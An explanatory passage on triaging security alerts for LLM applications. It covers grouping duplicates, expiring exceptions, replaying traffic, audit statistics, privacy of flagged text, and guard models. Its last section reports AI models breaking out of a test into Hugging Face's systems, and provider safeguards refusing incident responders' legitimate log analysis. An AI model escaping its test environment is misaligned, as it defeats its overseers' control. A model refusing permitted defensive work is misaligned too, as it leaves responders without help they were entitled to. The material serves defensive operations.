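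A vendor's severity ratings can't fully account for this. Microsoft rates a jailbreak attempt as medium whether or not the system blocked it. Its current list has instructions hidden in invisible characters as high, while the 2025 blog post has them as medium. A company that compares alerts over time should keep the original rating and add its own.

If 40 developers ask for the same setup guide in one week, the scanner will raise 40 alerts about the same line in it. Software can group these alerts into a single case when the rule, the string and the source file all match. The case should still list every user, time and destination, because the consequences can depend on where the string is sent. For example, the case should reopen if the assistant puts the line in an email to a customer.

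Repetition can be a sign of an attack. Microsoft has an alert for large numbers of identical requests, which attackers may send to run up a company's bill. Grouping repeated events to shorten the queue should therefore preserve the number of repeats.

### Exceptions that expire

The analyst's exception covers one string, in one file, under one rule, for the team that owns the database. The scanner still logs these matches but doesn't send them to the queue. An exception for the whole project folder would have been easier to write, but it would also hide any real password someone saves there later.

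The exception expires after 90 days because the facts that make the flag harmless can change. Someone might copy real customer records into the test database or open it to outside connections. The exception record names an owner who has to confirm that the facts still hold before renewing the exception.

The exception list should store a keyed hash of the password instead of the password itself. With an ordinary hash, anyone who obtained the list could hash common passwords and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a separate secret, so the list alone isn't enough to test guesses.

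### Replaying old traffic

Suppose the company wants fewer alerts and considers raising the entropy limit from 4.5 to 4.8. It can first test both limits on stored responses. In this invented example, 50,000 responses produce 400 alerts at 4.5 and 150 at 4.8.

On past traffic, the change removes 250 alerts, including the one about the setup guide. Analysts had judged 247 of them harmless and three to be real secrets, which the new limit would have missed. The company might therefore keep the old limit for files that contain live settings.

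Raising a limit only removes alerts, so the existing verdicts cover everything that changes. Lowering it or installing a new version of a classifier can flag texts that nobody has reviewed, so people have to label a sample of the new flags. Stored traffic may contain few real secrets, so the company should supplement it with known past cases and some invented keys.

The replay has to give the scanner the same input as before, including any files and tool results it read. A replay can't show how users would have reacted to a block, so detect mode on live traffic is a useful second test.

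### Auditing closed alerts

Analysts sometimes close an alert that they should have acted on, and nobody notices. To estimate how often this happens, a company can draw a random sample of closed alerts and ask a second person to judge them without seeing the first verdict.

Suppose the reviewer checks 300 closed alerts and finds no mistakes. If p is the share of all closed alerts that were real problems, the chance of drawing 300 without one is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

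p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

When a reviewer finds no mistakes in a sample, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. It divides 3 by the sample size, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For this sample of 300, the bound is 1%. If the reviewer had found one mistake, the bound would be about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% can still allow many missed problems. If the company closed 20,000 alerts last year, up to about 200 could have been real. If its analysts correctly acted on 100 others, they may have missed 200 of the 300 real problems that the scanner flagged. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 closed alerts without finding a mistake.

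The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every wrongly closed alert. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%. The sample contains only flagged texts, so a clean audit provides no information about harmful texts that the scanner passed. The company should separately review the closures that would have the most serious consequences if wrong, since a random sample may include very few of them.

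The same mathematics can help choose a scanner's settings. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact upper bound on the rate of missed attacks to choose the instructions for a guard model. When it compares several candidates from a fixed pool on the same examples, it requires stronger evidence for each, because one could do well by luck. With ten candidates, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by ten would raise the bound on the miss rate, after no misses in 300 attacks, from 1% to about 1.8%.

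### Measured benefits and working experience

Jawad and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for testing a setting before using it. In experiments on four datasets, the instructions they selected kept missed attacks within the chosen limit on separate test examples. However, they tested instructions rather than thresholds, and the guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the examples. A test that replays last month's traffic also depends on future traffic being similar.

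Studies discussed earlier partly support two other steps. Wu and colleagues' experiment with observed effects supports checking what happened next, and Uetz and colleagues' ranking experiment supports ordering the queue by more than a vendor's severity rating. Neither experiment involved analysts or flagged responses like the setup guide.

The arguments here for grouping duplicates, letting exceptions expire and auditing closed alerts are based on experience and reasoning. The rule of three is useful for working out how much a sample can prove, but it doesn't measure whether audits make analysts more careful. Microsoft says that adding user and application details to alerts makes triage more effective, but it gives no figures. A company could measure the effect by adding those details to a random half of its alerts and comparing triage times and the number of wrong verdicts between the two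 halves.

### Privacy and retention of flagged text

An alert about a password may expose it to more people. Microsoft's prompt evidence, when switched on, makes segments of prompts and responses available in two Microsoft portals and in any connected partner products. Everyone who can open the alert in those places may be able to read the password, or a user's question about an illness or a dispute with a manager.

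Switching the setting off protects users, but the analyst then has to judge the flag without seeing its text. A company can instead show her the flagged span with a little context and require her to record a reason before opening the whole conversation. It should also mask secrets in the copy sent to partner products. Microsoft tells developers not to put sensitive personal information in the user ID field, since the ID is enough to look up the person when necessary.

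Microsoft's separately licensed Purview service can process and store prompts and responses for audits, legal searches and other purposes. Such a store would make replays possible, but it would also be a valuable target for thieves. The company running the application could delete most raw text after 30 days and keep the verdict, scanner version and keyed hash for a year. For replays, it could keep a small set of responses with names and secrets replaced by invented ones of the same form. These periods are examples, and the company's legal duties may require others.

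If a flagged secret, such as a password, turns out to be real, replacing it protects the company better than trying to delete every copy, because any copy left in a log or backup will no longer work.

### When the triage assistant can't read the evidence

Many companies want a language model to do some of this work, but the model's provider may block the evidence the model has to read. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, warned about this in an essay on what it calls the "safety penalty". The essay's main example came from the AI platform Hugging Face.

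In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events using commercial models through their providers' APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

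The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers. They reconstructed the attack in hours, work they estimated would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Accounts of the incident differ. Talos writes that the model refused, but Hugging Face attributes the blocks to the providers' safeguards, which may be separate from the model. Talos adds that the switch delayed the response, which Hugging Face doesn't mention. Hugging Face doesn't name the blocked models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, and *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент*, by the Russian journalist Antipov (2026), both identify them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the blocks on Fable were probably detector errors by Anthropic's own standard, since its list of permitted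 uses includes log analysis and incident response.

A low average refusal rate can hide this problem, as it can with Fable 5's fallbacks. Suppose a triage assistant handles 1,000 alerts, of which 20 contain live attack code. It refuses 10 of those 20 and 20 of the other 980. The overall refusal rate is only 3%, but the assistant has failed on half of the alerts that probably matter most. If the software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", it will close those alerts.

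If the model refuses or returns an empty reply, or the provider blocks the request, the alert should therefore go to a person. Talos recommends measuring refusal rates, and the example suggests doing so separately for each kind of alert. Good results on ordinary logs, like those in Campbell and colleagues' study, don't guarantee good results during a serious attack.

Talos also recommends keeping a fallback model under the company's control. The company can host the model itself or rent managed computing power for it, and a gateway can automatically redirect requests that the main model refuses. Hosting requires expensive hardware and skilled staff. Two models may interpret the same evidence differently, so the record should show which model gave each verdict. The fallback also reads text written by attackers, so it should have no passwords and no tools that can change anything.

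Talos goes further and argues that the organisation, not its provider, should have the final say over what its security models may do. Talos gives no refusal counts, and one incident can't show how often such blocks happen. Hugging Face's advice is narrower: defenders should test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It explicitly doesn't oppose safeguards on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

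The company in the invented example could test its triage assistant on the setup guide, an old phishing email and the log of a past attack, after replacing any secrets. For each item, the assistant should either give a verdict with evidence or leave an open case in an analyst's queue.
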